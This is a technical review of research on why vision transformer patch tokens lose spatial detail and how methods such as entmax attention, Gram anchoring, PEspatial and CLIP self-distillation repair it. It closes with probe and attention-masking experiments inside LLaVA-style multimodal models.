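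Separating the normalization layers, which adds almost no parameters, gave about half of the total segmentation gain. Separate QKV projections helped only when the normalization layers were also separate. The version with 33% more parameters did worse than the one with 8% more, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

The position of the separated blocks also mattered. Marouani and colleagues used separate normalization throughout the network and gave the class token and patches separate weights in every layer of one half. Separating the first half gave 65.7 mIoU and separating the second gave 64.5. The second-half result was no better than the unmodified network and worse than separate normalization alone. The damage to patch tokens is clearest in the last layers, but in this experiment the useful change was in the early ones. Marouani and colleagues suggest that the class token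 and patches settle into a shared representation early on, after which separate weights make little difference.

The best version, with separate normalization and early QKV projections, improved segmentation whether or not the model had a remedy for long tokens, so it fixes something that registers do not. ADE20K mIoU rose from 45.7 to 47.3 with no remedy, from 45.6 to 47.5 with registers and from 46.2 to 48.4 with attention biases.

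Separate weights worked less consistently at other sizes. A ViT-B gained only 0.2 points on ADE20K and lost 0.1 on VOC. A ViT-H gained 1.1 points on ADE20K but lost 0.4 AP on COCO detection. DeiT-III, which has no patch-level loss, gained 0.9 points on ADE20K at base size and nothing at large size. Its VOC segmentation scores peaked around the middle of training and then dropped sharply. Separate weights raised the large model's scores in the first half of training, but the later drop erased most of the gain.

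### Sparse attention

Another approach changes how attention turns scores into weights. The usual function, softmax, makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. An exponential is never zero, so every patch receives a little of every other patch, however irrelevant. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, introduced a family of alternatives called entmax for machine translation and word inflection, and *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) applied it to transformer attention. A parameter α sets how sparse the weights are. With α = 1, entmax is the same as softmax, and any larger α can produce weights of exactly zero. For α = 1.5, the weight on token i is:

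- weight_i = [max(0, (z_i − τ)/2)]²

Here z_i is the attention score and τ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Any token with a score at or below τ gets a weight of zero. Because no weight can exceed one, τ is at most 2 below the highest score, so any token that scores at least 2 below the highest gets a weight of zero.

Suppose a patch on a dog attends to 196 patches, of which ten show the dog and score 4, and 186 show the background and score 0. Under softmax, the dog patches share about 75% of the attention and the background gets about 25%. Under entmax-1.5, patches that score below about 3.37 get no attention, so each dog patch gets 10% and the background gets nothing. Softmax gives the most attention to irrelevant patches when there are many of them, as in most photographs.

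The threshold depends on all the scores, and according to *AdaSplash-2* (2026), entmax has no direct closed-form solution in general. For α = 1.5, Peters and colleagues found an exact method that sorts the scores and solves a quadratic equation. With partial sorting, it ran almost as fast as softmax on a GPU.

Su replaced softmax with entmax-1.5 in every layer of a small DINO model and compared it with three other versions, all trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet-1k. Shallow layers had located objects better than deep ones but segmented them worse, so Su concluded that patches need some global context and that mixing should be more selective. With entmax, each patch can still attend to any part of the image, unlike with attention restricted to small windows.

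| Version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC mIoU | ADE20K mIoU | Cityscapes mIoU | NYUv2 depth RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 | 0.834 |
| Four registers | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 | 0.814 |
| Separate class-token weights | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 | 0.829 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 | 0.829 |

Entmax raised segmentation scores by 6.0 points on VOC, 2.1 on ADE20K and 1.1 on Cityscapes, while ImageNet accuracy rose slightly. Registers improved the VOC score but lowered the other two, which is unsurprising because the original DINO has no long tokens for registers to absorb. Depth estimation results differed little. The depth probe also used the class token and patches from four layers, which may have made up for weaknesses in the final patch tokens.

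These results come from one small model, one training length and apparently one run per version, all of which Su lists as limitations. The reported dense scores are the best validation scores reached while training each probe, which makes every version look somewhat better than it is. Even the best version segments far worse than DINOv2, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold in a strong encoder. The table covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show whether entmax slowed the degradation during training or raised the scores throughout.

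Su changed every attention weight at once, so the gain could come from patches attending less to unrelated patches, from patches attending less to the class token, or from the class token attending to patches more selectively. Applying entmax to only one of these types of attention at a time would distinguish the three explanations.

### The lazy-aggregation hypothesis

Vision transformers had much lower point-in-box scores than a ResNet on Shi and colleagues' bounding-box test. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the image summary forms. They propose that an image-level loss does not tell the network where the object is, and that global attention lets information about the object spread into the background, which usually has more patches. The network then represents the whole image through those background patches, a shortcut they call lazy aggregation.

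They tested the idea on models that learn from ImageNet labels:

- **Masking patches.** They removed patches from the input according to their similarity to the class token. Removing more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy, and in one case accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Removing the least similar 70% cut it by up to 60%.
- **Following training.** The point-in-box score stayed between about 0.42 and 0.44 throughout training while accuracy rose steadily.
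- **Larger patches.** Patches of 28 pixels instead of 16 reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%.
- **Shorter-range attention.** Restricting every layer of a ViT-S to small windows raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

The masking result supports only part of the hypothesis. If the network depended on background patches to classify the image, removing them should have hurt classification. The result fits better with the idea that those patches receive information about the object but supply nothing essential. Lazy aggregation also poorly explains training-time degradation, in which segmentation improves and then gets worse, because the training curve was flat. The last two tests do show that global attention contributes to the low score, though both also weakened the classifier.

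Shi and colleagues then changed how the network forms its image vector. Their method, LaSt-ViT, builds each entry of the vector from a different selection of patches:

1. Smooth each patch token along its list of entries, which gives a filtered value x̂ beside each original value x.
2. Give each entry a stability score, x̂ / (|x̂ − x| + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
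3. For each entry, pick the K patches with the highest scores and average their original values.

They expect foreground patches to vary less from one entry to the next, so the selection should favour objects. But the order of entries in an ordinary transformer is arbitrary, so smoothing across neighbouring entries means little unless training with this pooling gives the order a meaning. The score also has x̂ in its numerator, so it favours large positive values, much as max pooling does.

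With this pooling, the point-in-box score rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for the model trained on labels, from 39.8% to 50.1% for CLIP, and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO. When CLIP patches were matched directly to class names, ViT-B/16 rose from 49.0 to 75.0 mIoU on VOC and from 3.1 to 8.3 on ADE20K, and ViT-L/14 rose from 17.1 to 72.4 on VOC. An open-vocabulary detector with a frozen ViT-B/16 rose from 17.5 to 33.3 AP on unseen COCO classes, counting a box as correct at 50% overlap.

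Shi and colleagues compared pooling methods by training OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with each one, then segmenting VOC images by matching patches to text.

| Pooling | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Maximum of each entry | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| LaSt-ViT, 98 patches per entry | 56.2 | 75.9 |

Ordinary max pooling gives most of the segmentation gain, so selecting patches matters most. The stability score adds a smaller improvement in both columns. Averaging all patches scores only 13.5, although it also trains every patch output directly, so a direct training signal for each patch is evidently not enough when the loss depends only on their average.

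Most of this gain may come from better matching to text, which is a separate problem from lost spatial detail. Editing the last block of a standard CLIP ViT-B/16 gives about 17 mIoU on ADE20K without retraining, roughly twice LaSt-ViT's 8.3. Su's layer tests also weaken the case for using the point-in-box score to measure dense feature quality.

### Objective, attention or shared weights

Marouani and colleagues also used the DINOv2 method to train CaiT, an older design in which the patches go through the main network alone. The class token joins only in two final layers, where it collects information from the finished patches, so the patches get no information from it. If the class-token readout were the main cause of poor patch tokens, CaiT should do better than the standard design. Instead, ADE20K mIoU fell from 45.7 to 43.5 and detection from 45.6 to 43.1 AP. With attention biases, ADE20K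 still fell by 0.9 points, although detection rose by 0.8 AP.

The result does not rule out the class token as a partial cause, because without it the patches may have to store more global information themselves, as presumably happens in PEcore G. But it shows that keeping the class token away from the patches is not enough, while letting them interact through partly separate weights does help. Blocking the readout in finished DINOv2 models lowered the norms of global tokens, which is not the same as learning better patch tokens during pretraining.

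The evidence that shared weights do some harm is the strongest, because the gain appeared with three different treatments of long tokens and the change added almost no parameters. But the harm is modest, at about two mIoU points in a ViT-L, and shared weights do not explain why DeiT-III's segmentation collapses late in training. The evidence on the attention function suggests a larger effect but is much weaker. Entmax and windowed attention both reduce mixing with irrelevant patches, but only entmax did so without lowering classification accuracy. This suggests that unselective mixing does more harm than long-range mixing, which fits the success of last-block edits that let each patch attend across the whole image. Su's single small model is too little evidence to say whether this holds for encoders with billions of parameters.

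The effect of the global objective is the hardest to judge, because none of these experiments replaced it while holding the rest fixed. As a cause of lost spatial detail, it fits the Perception Encoder results well. That model's loss acts on a single image vector, and after the second version, changes that improved the middle layers no longer improved the output. It also fits DeiT-III, which has only an image-level loss and loses segmentation quality late in training. But a missing patch-level loss cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 had one and still deteriorated. The image-level loss may outweigh the patch-level loss as training continues.

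Bolya and colleagues reported both the best and the last layer for every version of their recipe. Marouani and colleagues and Su mostly evaluated the output, so their changes may have improved every layer equally without narrowing the gap between the best layer and the last. Evaluating every layer of each pair of models would show whether the gap narrowed. Testing the objective requires changing the loss during pretraining, as Gram anchoring does.

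## Repairing patch features with an added loss

Siméoni and colleagues added a repair stage called Gram anchoring to DINOv3 after its segmentation scores had fallen. It keeps the original training losses and adds one that acts only on the similarities between patches. Related methods repair finished encoders such as PEcore G and CLIP in a small fraction of the original training time. Some take their target from the encoder itself, such as from an earlier checkpoint or a middle layer, while others take it from a different model. If the target comes from a different model, a successful repair doesn't show that the encoder ever had the missing detail, because the other model may have supplied it.

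### Gram anchoring in DINOv3

For each image, the loss compares the student's patch tokens with those of an earlier checkpoint, the Gram teacher:

1. Scale every patch token to length one, so that the product of two tokens is their cosine similarity. The student's tokens form the rows of a matrix X_S, and the Gram teacher's tokens form the rows of X_G.
2. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose. This gives the Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between every pair of patches.
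3. Subtract one table from the other, square every entry and add up the results.

- L_Gram = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

A 256-pixel training crop has 256 patches, so each table has 65,536 entries.

Suppose an image has three patches: a dog's head with the feature (1, 0), its legs half hidden in grass with (0.8, 0.6), and plain grass with (0, 1). The head and legs have a similarity of 0.8, the legs and grass 0.6, and the head and grass 0. If training turns all three vectors by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Every feature has changed, but the similarities are the same, so the loss is zero. If training adds the same perpendicular unit vector to every patch, the similarities rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 after rescaling to unit length. The loss sums the squared changes over a table of similarities that lists each pair twice, so it is 2 × (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.6.

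Gram anchoring penalises patches for becoming more alike while letting the other losses keep changing the features. Siméoni and colleagues chose this design because global and dense performance had been largely uncorrelated in their experiments. The loss only compares patches within one image, so it does not make the features of dogs in different photographs more similar. A linear segmentation probe needs that similarity, which has to come from the other losses.

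They switched the loss on only after one million iterations to save computation, and it still repaired badly degraded features. Scores on dense tasks rose within the first 10,000 iterations. The researchers replaced the Gram teacher with the current main teacher every 10,000 iterations, and ADE20K scores rose further after these updates. The iBOT patch loss also fell faster than before, while the image-level loss hardly changed.

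In a high-resolution variant, the Gram teacher receives the image at twice the usual width and height. The researchers then shrink its feature map to the student's grid, which averages out noise between neighbouring patches. The table shows the results with linear layers on the 7B model.

| Gram teacher | Teacher's input size | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 depth RMSE (lower is better) |
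|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| Checkpoint at 200,000 iterations | 256 pixels | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Checkpoint at 200,000 iterations | 512 pixels | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Checkpoint at 100,000 iterations | 512 pixels | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

At ordinary resolution, Gram anchoring brought the ADE20K score to 53.6, close to the 53.0 of the separate run that stopped after 150,000 iterations, so it roughly undid the degradation during training. The high-resolution teacher added another 2.1 points, an improvement on what the model had before the degradation. Using the checkpoint from one million iterations as the Gram teacher gave worse results because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. Later updates to the Gram teacher presumably work because the main teacher has been partly repaired by then.

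The finished model scored 86.6 mIoU on PASCAL VOC with a linear layer, compared with 83.1 for DINOv2. The difference also reflects a larger network, new data and a further training stage of 10,000 iterations on images of up to 768 pixels. Siméoni and colleagues kept Gram anchoring on during this stage, and dense performance fell significantly without it.

*HERO* (2026) reuses the recipe for an encoder of microscope images of tumour tissue. Training continued for 20,000 steps with a Gram loss weighted at 0.1, and the anchor was again the teacher from step 200,000, before dense quality began to decline. The anchor received 448-pixel crops without colour changes, which makes its patch similarities cleaner than the student's.

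### Similar patches and readable detail

Preserving the similarities between patches does not guarantee that the tokens keep fine visual detail. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured appearance and correspondence separately. For appearance, they trained a linear decoder to predict the colours, edges and texture of each patch from its token. For correspondence, they encoded a crop and checked whether its patches matched the right part of the full image.

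They first compared DINO models trained with and without the iBOT loss, in four sizes, for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k. In the small and base models, adding iBOT clearly weakened correspondence but left appearance about as readable as it was without iBOT. In the large and huge models, it preserved or improved correspondence, but all six measures of appearance fell in the last block. So even a loss that gives every patch its own target can make local detail harder to read. The target is another network's output rather than the pixels, so it may omit details that distinguish two windows on the same wall.

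Weng and colleagues then applied Gram anchoring with two kinds of anchor, an earlier checkpoint trained with iBOT and a model trained with DINO alone. The DINO anchor substantially improved correspondence in the base model. In the large model, it made appearance easier to decode from the deep layers but did not consistently improve correspondence.

The three-patch example suggests one reason why one of the two properties can hold without the other. If each image's tokens were rotated by a different angle, every Gram matrix would stay the same, but a single linear decoder could no longer recover colour from all the images. The experiment does not test this explanation. The anchor also limits the repair, because the loss can only transfer relationships already present in the anchor's tokens.

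### Moving a middle layer to the output

PEcore G had no early checkpoint to return to, but some of its earlier layers had better patch features than the last one. Tracking worked best at layer 32 and detection at around layer 40, so no single layer was best for both. Bolya and colleagues therefore gave the last layer two training targets, one for meaning and one for local precision, and called the resulting model PEspatial.

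The target for meaning is layer 41 of the original network, with its weights frozen. The student starts as a copy of the same network, and its layer 50 learns to match the frozen layer 41, patch by patch:

- L_core = −(average cosine similarity between the student's layer 50 and the frozen layer 41)

The published formula is missing a minus sign, which it needs because training must raise this similarity. The researchers hid 75% of the patches from the student and randomly skipped parts of its layers, so it had to predict the target from incomplete input. They call the choice of layer 41 fairly arbitrary and expect any layer near 40 to work.

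The target for local precision comes from SAM 2.1, a segmentation model that outlines the object at a given point. Bolya and colleagues avoided its internal features, which contain global tokens, and used its mask outputs instead:

1. Place 1,024 points on the image in a 32 by 32 grid.
2. For each point, have SAM 2.1 score every location by how likely it is to belong to the same object.
3. Give each location the list of its 1,024 scores. Two locations on the same object will have similar lists.
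4. Compute the cosine similarities between these lists, and train the student's patch similarities to match them.

- L_loc = average over all pairs of patches of (student similarity − SAM similarity)²

This is nearly the same loss as Gram anchoring with a different teacher. Before the comparison, the researchers sharpened each SAM similarity x to e^(20(x − 1)). A similarity of 1 stays at 1, but 0.9 becomes 0.14 and 0.5 becomes almost zero, so only closely matching locations count as similar in the target.

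With layer 41 as the only target, the last layer did well on detection, depth and segmentation but poorly on tracking. With SAM as the only target, only tracking improved. With both targets, the last layer improved on all the tasks, although tracking improved less than with SAM alone.

| Features | DAVIS tracking, J&F | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 depth RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G, last layer | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.309 |
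| PEcore G, best layer for each task | 56.8 | 41.5 | 0.249 |
| PEspatial, last layer | 61.5 | 48.9 | 0.275 |

The fine-tuning took 24,000 steps and about 300 million images, roughly 0.3% of the 86 billion samples in pretraining. Depth estimation from the last layer improved, but it is still worse than from layer 39 of the original network. Segmentation and tracking are better than from any layer of the original network, so the repair did not simply copy the best features to the output.

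### CLIP as its own teacher

CLIP recognises a dog well in a close crop, because its training fitted the class token to whole images. It is much worse at recognising the dog from the patch tokens of a wider scene. CLIPSelf, an earlier fine-tuning method, uses CLIP's class tokens for crops to improve its patch tokens. A frozen copy of CLIP encodes the crop and outputs its class token. The copy being fine-tuned encodes the whole image, averages its patch tokens over the same region, and is trained to match that class token. The method needs no captions or labels.

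The usual test averages the patch tokens over each annotated region of a COCO image and compares the result with the text vectors of the class names. Fine-tuning EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16, a CLIP variant, with CLIPSelf raised accuracy on object boxes from 18.2% to 74.0%.

However, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining CLIP's Spatial Awareness*, found that CLIPSelf made the patch tokens worse for segmentation that uses visual features alone. When they segmented Cityscapes by grouping the tokens, without labels or text, the score fell from 22.6 mIoU for the original CLIP to 17.1 after CLIPSelf and 16.2 after RegionCLIP, which aligns regions with text directly. Averaging may be the cause. The loss acts on the average of a region, so, much like the image-level loss in CLIP's pretraining, it does not control how individual patches inside that region differ.

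Qiu and colleagues therefore added a loss that keeps the similarities between patches in each region close to those of the frozen CLIP. Accuracy on regions of "stuff", such as sky and grass, rose from 36.8% to 49.4%. Their loss converts each patch's similarities to probabilities with a softmax and compares the probabilities. A version that used the squared distance between the similarity tables, the same kind of distance as in Gram anchoring, did slightly worse than CLIPSelf alone. Their setting and that of Gram anchoring differ too much to say which form of loss is better in general.

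The frozen CLIP's similarities are themselves noisy, and an experiment suggested why. The researchers pasted one image into many others at random positions, encoded each combination with frozen CLIP, and averaged the tokens that belonged to the pasted image. The local structure became clearer as they averaged over more backgrounds. Each token apparently contains information about its surroundings that obscures its own content, and averaging over different surroundings partly cancels out that information.

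Averaging over many backgrounds is too slow for practical use, so they trained a small network, the Refiner, to do the same in one pass:

1. The early blocks of CLIP, with frozen weights, process the whole image.
2. The Refiner, which starts as a copy of CLIP's last four blocks (six for ViT-L), receives only the tokens from one region.
3. It learns to reproduce the tokens that the complete frozen CLIP gives for a crop of that region, with nothing else in view.
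4. The student then learns the similarities between the Refiner's tokens in place of the original ones.

With the Refiner, the unsupervised Cityscapes score was 23.0, slightly above the original CLIP's. The usual detection benchmark, OV-COCO, trains a detector on 48 classes and tests it on 17 others that it must recognise by name. AP on the new classes, counting a box as correct at 50% overlap, rose from 37.6 with CLIPSelf to 40.9 with the Refiner. These results involved no other vision model.

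Covert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, also used CLIP as its own teacher, but they hid patches instead of cropping regions. Their procedure, MaskEmbed, trains an encoder g and a small decoder h against the frozen original model f:

- loss = ‖h(m(g(x))) − f(m(x))‖², averaged over images x and random masks m

The teacher receives an image with some patches missing. The student encodes the whole image, and the mask then removes the tokens for the missing patches from its output. The decoder has to reproduce the teacher's output from the remaining tokens. If the student stored information about a dog in the token of a lawn patch, the decoder would lack that information whenever the mask removed the lawn but left the dog, and its error would rise. Training should therefore move information back to the patch it came from.

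With a frozen CLIP ViT-B and a two-layer transformer head, MaskEmbed raised average recall for the classes present in each patch from 44.6% to 46.3%, while CLIPSelf lowered it to 36.2%. Covert and colleagues attribute the drop to CLIPSelf's averaging step rather than its crops, because a version of MaskEmbed that averaged tokens instead of using a decoder also scored below the original model, at 41.0%. The gain from full MaskEmbed is small, at least for ViT-B. The head could already gather information from several tokens, so it may have been able to recover some of the same information without MaskEmbed.

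MaskEmbed ran for five epochs on ImageNet-21k, using less than 1% of the compute for CLIP's pretraining. But it changes the tokens' embedding space. The model can no longer classify images by comparing them with text, and a language model that uses the tokens needs the trained decoder as its adapter. With an ordinary adapter, the fine-tuned tokens did slightly worse than the originals.

### Borrowing similarities from another model

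DeCLIP and DenseRC also train CLIP using its own output on image crops, but they take the target patch similarities from a separate vision model. While developing DeCLIP, Wang and colleagues found that these two targets can conflict. They first applied both to the same patch features, with SAM as the separate model. Segmentation improved, but region classification got worse than with the crop loss alone.

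DeCLIP avoids the conflict by splitting CLIP's last attention step into two kinds of feature. The "context" features are the query vectors, which determine the attention weights between patches and are trained to match the outside model's similarities. The "content" features are the attention step's output, the weighted sums of value vectors, and are trained on the crops. As in ClearCLIP, the attention compares queries with queries, and the block has no residual connection.

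| Training | Objects, accuracy (%) | Stuff, accuracy (%) | PASCAL Context mIoU | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops only | 69.5 | 44.6 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| Crops and SAM, same features | 65.6 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 28.7 |
| Crops and SAM, separate features (DeCLIP) | 75.0 | 51.8 | 35.3 | 32.3 |

The separation helped on all four measures. Results also depended on which outside model served as the teacher. With base-sized teachers, object accuracy was 67.6% with the original DINO (16-pixel patches), 75.0% with SAM and 77.2% with DINOv2, though DINO did better than SAM on segmentation. DINOv2 was best overall, and a larger version of it improved classification slightly but lowered segmentation scores.

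Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing CLIP for Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception*, argue that the features DeCLIP trains are themselves a poor match for the crop's class token. Their method, DenseRC, starts from how CLIP forms that token. Each layer adds a weighted sum of the patches' value vectors to it, so the final class token is approximately a sum of value vectors from many layers. DenseRC therefore builds each patch's feature from its own value vectors in the last three layers. A small gate, shared across the layers, decides how strongly each attention head contributes:

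- feature of a patch = sum over the last three layers of (head gates × value vectors)

The gate adds only about 9,000 parameters and does not mix patches. Liu and colleagues justify leaving mixing out mathematically. If a patch's feature includes a share S of an unrelated patch, the expected error gains a positive term proportional to S². The derivation assumes that cross terms between patches are negligible and that the rest of the error can be made equally small with or without mixing. It also leaves out the possible benefit of averaging noisy patches from the same object, so it doesn't show that mixing always hurts. Even without mixing in the gate, the value vectors already contain information that earlier layers mixed between patches.

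On OV-COCO, DenseRC reached 45.6 AP on new classes with ViT-B/16, 4.5 points above DeCLIP. Unlike DeCLIP, it applies both losses to the same features, and using both worked better than using either alone. The conflict that Wang and colleagues found therefore depends on which features the losses act on.

In the supplement, Liu and colleagues report that when they used DINOv3, a repaired encoder, as the outside teacher, the patches in its last layer were considerably more alike than those in DINOv2's. They took similarities from the second-to-last layer instead and got nearly the same results as with DINOv2. FoRIS had also found the last layer of a DINOv3 model much worse for blood vessels than the layer before it.

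### Whether the detail was already in the network

The success of a short repair suggests that the encoder already had most of what it needed, since it would be surprising if PEcore G could learn local structure from scratch on 0.3% of the pretraining samples. Some of the gain may still come from the teacher, and the best original layers give a rough way to estimate how much. On tracking, PEspatial scored 18.7 points higher than the original last layer, but the best original layer was already 14.0 points higher. On ADE20K, PEspatial gained 10.3 points, while the best original layer was only 2.9 points higher than the last. Most of the segmentation gain was therefore not available from any single original layer, at least with a linear probe.

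SAM probably contributed to that gain, because its training included human-made masks. But SAM cannot explain the gain by itself, since training with SAM alone made segmentation worse. The extra fine-tuning may also have made information that was already present easier for a linear layer to extract.

The CLIP methods allow a more direct comparison, because they share a detector and a benchmark. The table shows OV-COCO AP on new classes.

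| Method | Outside vision model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPSelf | No | 37.6 | 44.3 |
| CLIPSelf with frozen CLIP's similarities | No | 39.1 | 46.5 |
| CLIPSelf with the Refiner's similarities | No | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| DeCLIP | Yes | 41.1 | 46.2 |
| DenseRC | Yes | 45.6 | 54.8 |

The Refiner comes within 0.2 points of DeCLIP on the smaller encoder and beats it by 1.9 points on the larger one, so an outside teacher is not needed for a gain of that size. DenseRC does much better than both, but it changes the features as well as the teaching. Its lead over DeCLIP is almost entirely on new classes. The two differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the classes the detector trained on, so DenseRC seems to improve the match with unfamiliar class names more than the ability to find objects.

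Liu and colleagues also tested DenseRC's two teachers separately:

| Training of EVA-CLIP ViT-B/16 | Object boxes, accuracy (%) | Stuff, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| CLIP's own crops | 75.3 | 50.5 |
| DINOv2's similarities | 65.9 | 51.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 55.8 |

CLIP's own crops give nearly the full gain on boxes. DINOv2 adds 1.4 points on boxes and 5.3 on stuff. DINOv2's training involved no text, so its similarities cannot have taught CLIP which patches match the word "dog". CLIP must already have had that knowledge, even when DINOv2 is the only teacher. Training DenseRC on just 1,464 PASCAL VOC images raised box accuracy to 70.0%, which supports this, since so few images are unlikely to teach many new concepts.

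However, the experiment does not test the new features without training. Edits to CLIP's last block can triple segmentation scores with no training, so some of the rise from 18.2% may come from using value vectors and dropping the residual connection. Without that test, we can't tell how much either loss contributed.

The teacher in Gram anchoring is an earlier state of the same network, so the target contains structure that the current output has lost. The fast recovery shows that the weights had not moved far from ones that produce good patch similarities. It does not show that the degraded tokens still held the detail, because the loss can change every layer of the network. In the high-resolution variant, the teacher also receives pixels that the student does not, so some of the last 2.1 points on ADE20K may come from that extra information.

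The layers before the Refiner stay frozen, so in ViT-B everything it produces comes from the tokens after the eighth of CLIP's twelve blocks. Those tokens must therefore still hold the local detail it recovers. Qiu and colleagues also tried a randomly initialised Refiner on top of the complete CLIP. It reached 39.9 AP on OV-COCO, compared with 40.9 for the standard Refiner and 39.1 for no Refiner. The final tokens may therefore hold some of that detail too, but the 0.8-point gain over no Refiner is too small to show how much.

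## Probes and attention knockouts inside multimodal language models

A multimodal language model answers questions about an image by passing an encoder's patch tokens through a language model, which adds about thirty more layers that were originally trained on text. Probes in those layers show what happens to spatial detail after it leaves the encoder. They also help show whether poor answers come from poor patch tokens or from a language model that makes little use of good ones.

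### From encoder to answer

Many open models follow the design of LLaVA-1.5. Its encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, turns a 336-pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patch tokens. A two-layer network called an adapter converts each patch token separately into a vector of the size that the language model uses for words. The language model receives these vectors row by row from the top left, followed by the user's question.

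The encoder stays frozen through both stages of training. The first stage trains only the adapter, on 558,000 captioned images. The second trains the adapter and the language model together on 665,000 instructions and questions with answers. Both stages use the next-token loss, which scores only the predicted text. As in CLIP's pretraining, no patch token has a target of its own.

The language model uses causal attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The image comes before the question, so the question cannot change the image tokens. In every layer, the answer tokens attend to the layer's inputs at the image positions. Since no layer follows the last one, its outputs at those positions have no effect on the answer.

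### Segmentation at every stage

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5 with the language model Vicuna-7B, one each with CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP as the encoder. They froze each finished model and trained a separate linear probe on the encoder's output, on the adapter's output and on each layer of the language model. The table gives the probes' mIoU on ADE20K.

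| Encoder | Encoder output | Adapter output | Best language layer | Best language layer minus encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.4 | 33.2 | 40.7 | +6.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 45.6 | 42.9 | 44.5 | −1.1 |
| SigLIP so400m | 38.7 | 31.4 | 35.4 | −3.3 |

The score dropped at the adapter for all three encoders, but by only 1.2 points for CLIP, compared with 7.3 for SigLIP. The adapter handles each token separately, so it cannot have moved detail between patches. It either discarded some of the detail or put it in a form that a linear layer decodes less well.

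In the language model, the scores rose steeply over the early layers and then levelled off, though SigLIP's later declined. With CLIP, the best layer scored well above the encoder. Wu and colleagues found the same recovery on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, and the same drop and recovery in two other multimodal models, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL.

The comparison with the encoder slightly favours the language model. Its score comes from the best of many layers, and its tokens have 4,096 entries compared with CLIP's 1,024, which makes its probe larger. But the adapter's output also has 4,096 entries, so probe size cannot explain the rise in score from the adapter to the later layers.

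Wu and colleagues attribute CLIP's strong recovery to its text training, which makes its features more compatible with a language model. SigLIP also learned from text, yet it recovered only 4.0 points and stayed below its encoder's score. CLIP started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve, while DINOv2 had the least. Three encoders are too few to separate these explanations.

The recovery is mostly in class labels. In the example images, the probe on the adapter's output confuses wall with bed, and later layers correct this. Wu and colleagues say the language layers do not restore fine detail missing from the encoder. This is reasonable, but mIoU on ADE20K with a 24 by 24 grid is too coarse to test it.

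### Hiding patches from one another

To find out what drives the recovery, Wu and colleagues blocked attention between image tokens. They chose images in which the probe mislabels some patches, such as ceiling patches labelled as sky. For one class at a time, they set every image token's attention scores for all patches with that label to minus infinity in every language layer. The softmax turns these scores into weights of zero, so no image token, including the blocked patches themselves, receives anything from the blocked patches. The blocked patches can still attend to the rest of the image.

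Hiding the patches labelled "sky" made the errors disappear sooner than in the unmodified model. Hiding the patches correctly labelled "ceiling" made them last longer and sometimes spread. The researchers repeated the test for patches wrongly labelled as sky, ceiling or grass, averaged over many images, and got the same result. They conclude that correctly labelled patches pull mislabelled ones towards the right class through attention.

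The opposite effects are good evidence that attention between patches matters, because a general disturbance would probably have made both cases worse. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the averaged measure counts how many patches keep their original wrong label, so a ceiling patch that changes from "sky" to "wall" counts as corrected. The experiment also had no control that hid an equal number of unrelated patches.

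Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, switched off parts of self-attention in three CLIP-based models. When the visual tokens carried less context from the rest of the image, the language model largely compensated. With full context, CLIP's tokens already held semantic information that the language model could read directly.

### Attention in both directions

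Causal attention puts the first patches at a disadvantage because each patch can attend only to itself and the patches before it, so the top-left patch cannot attend to any other part of the image. Wu and colleagues therefore retrained all three models with a mask that lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions and keeps the text causal.

In the CLIP model, accuracy on the top-left patch rose from 62.0% to 76.3%. Accuracy on the next two patches rose by 10.8 and 8.6 points, and the gains shrank further along the sequence. The table shows the effect on ADE20K mIoU.

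| Encoder | One-way attention, adapter / best language layer | Two-way attention, adapter / best language layer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33.22 / 40.74 | 32.68 / 41.16 |
| DINOv2-L | 42.90 / 44.50 | 40.47 / 44.82 |
| SigLIP so400m | 31.44 / 35.39 | 32.39 / 41.26 |

The gains of 0.4 points for CLIP and 0.3 for DINOv2 are too small to mean much, since the two DINOv2 models already differ by 2.4 points at the adapter. SigLIP's score changed far more. With one-way attention it peaked at 35.39 at layer 12 and then declined, but with two-way attention it kept rising to 41.26 at layer 32, 2.6 points above the encoder's.

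A handicap that affects only the first few of 729 patches cannot explain a gain of almost six points, so the cause of SigLIP's decline under one-way attention is still unknown. If the researchers trained each version only once, the decline could also be the result of an unlucky run.

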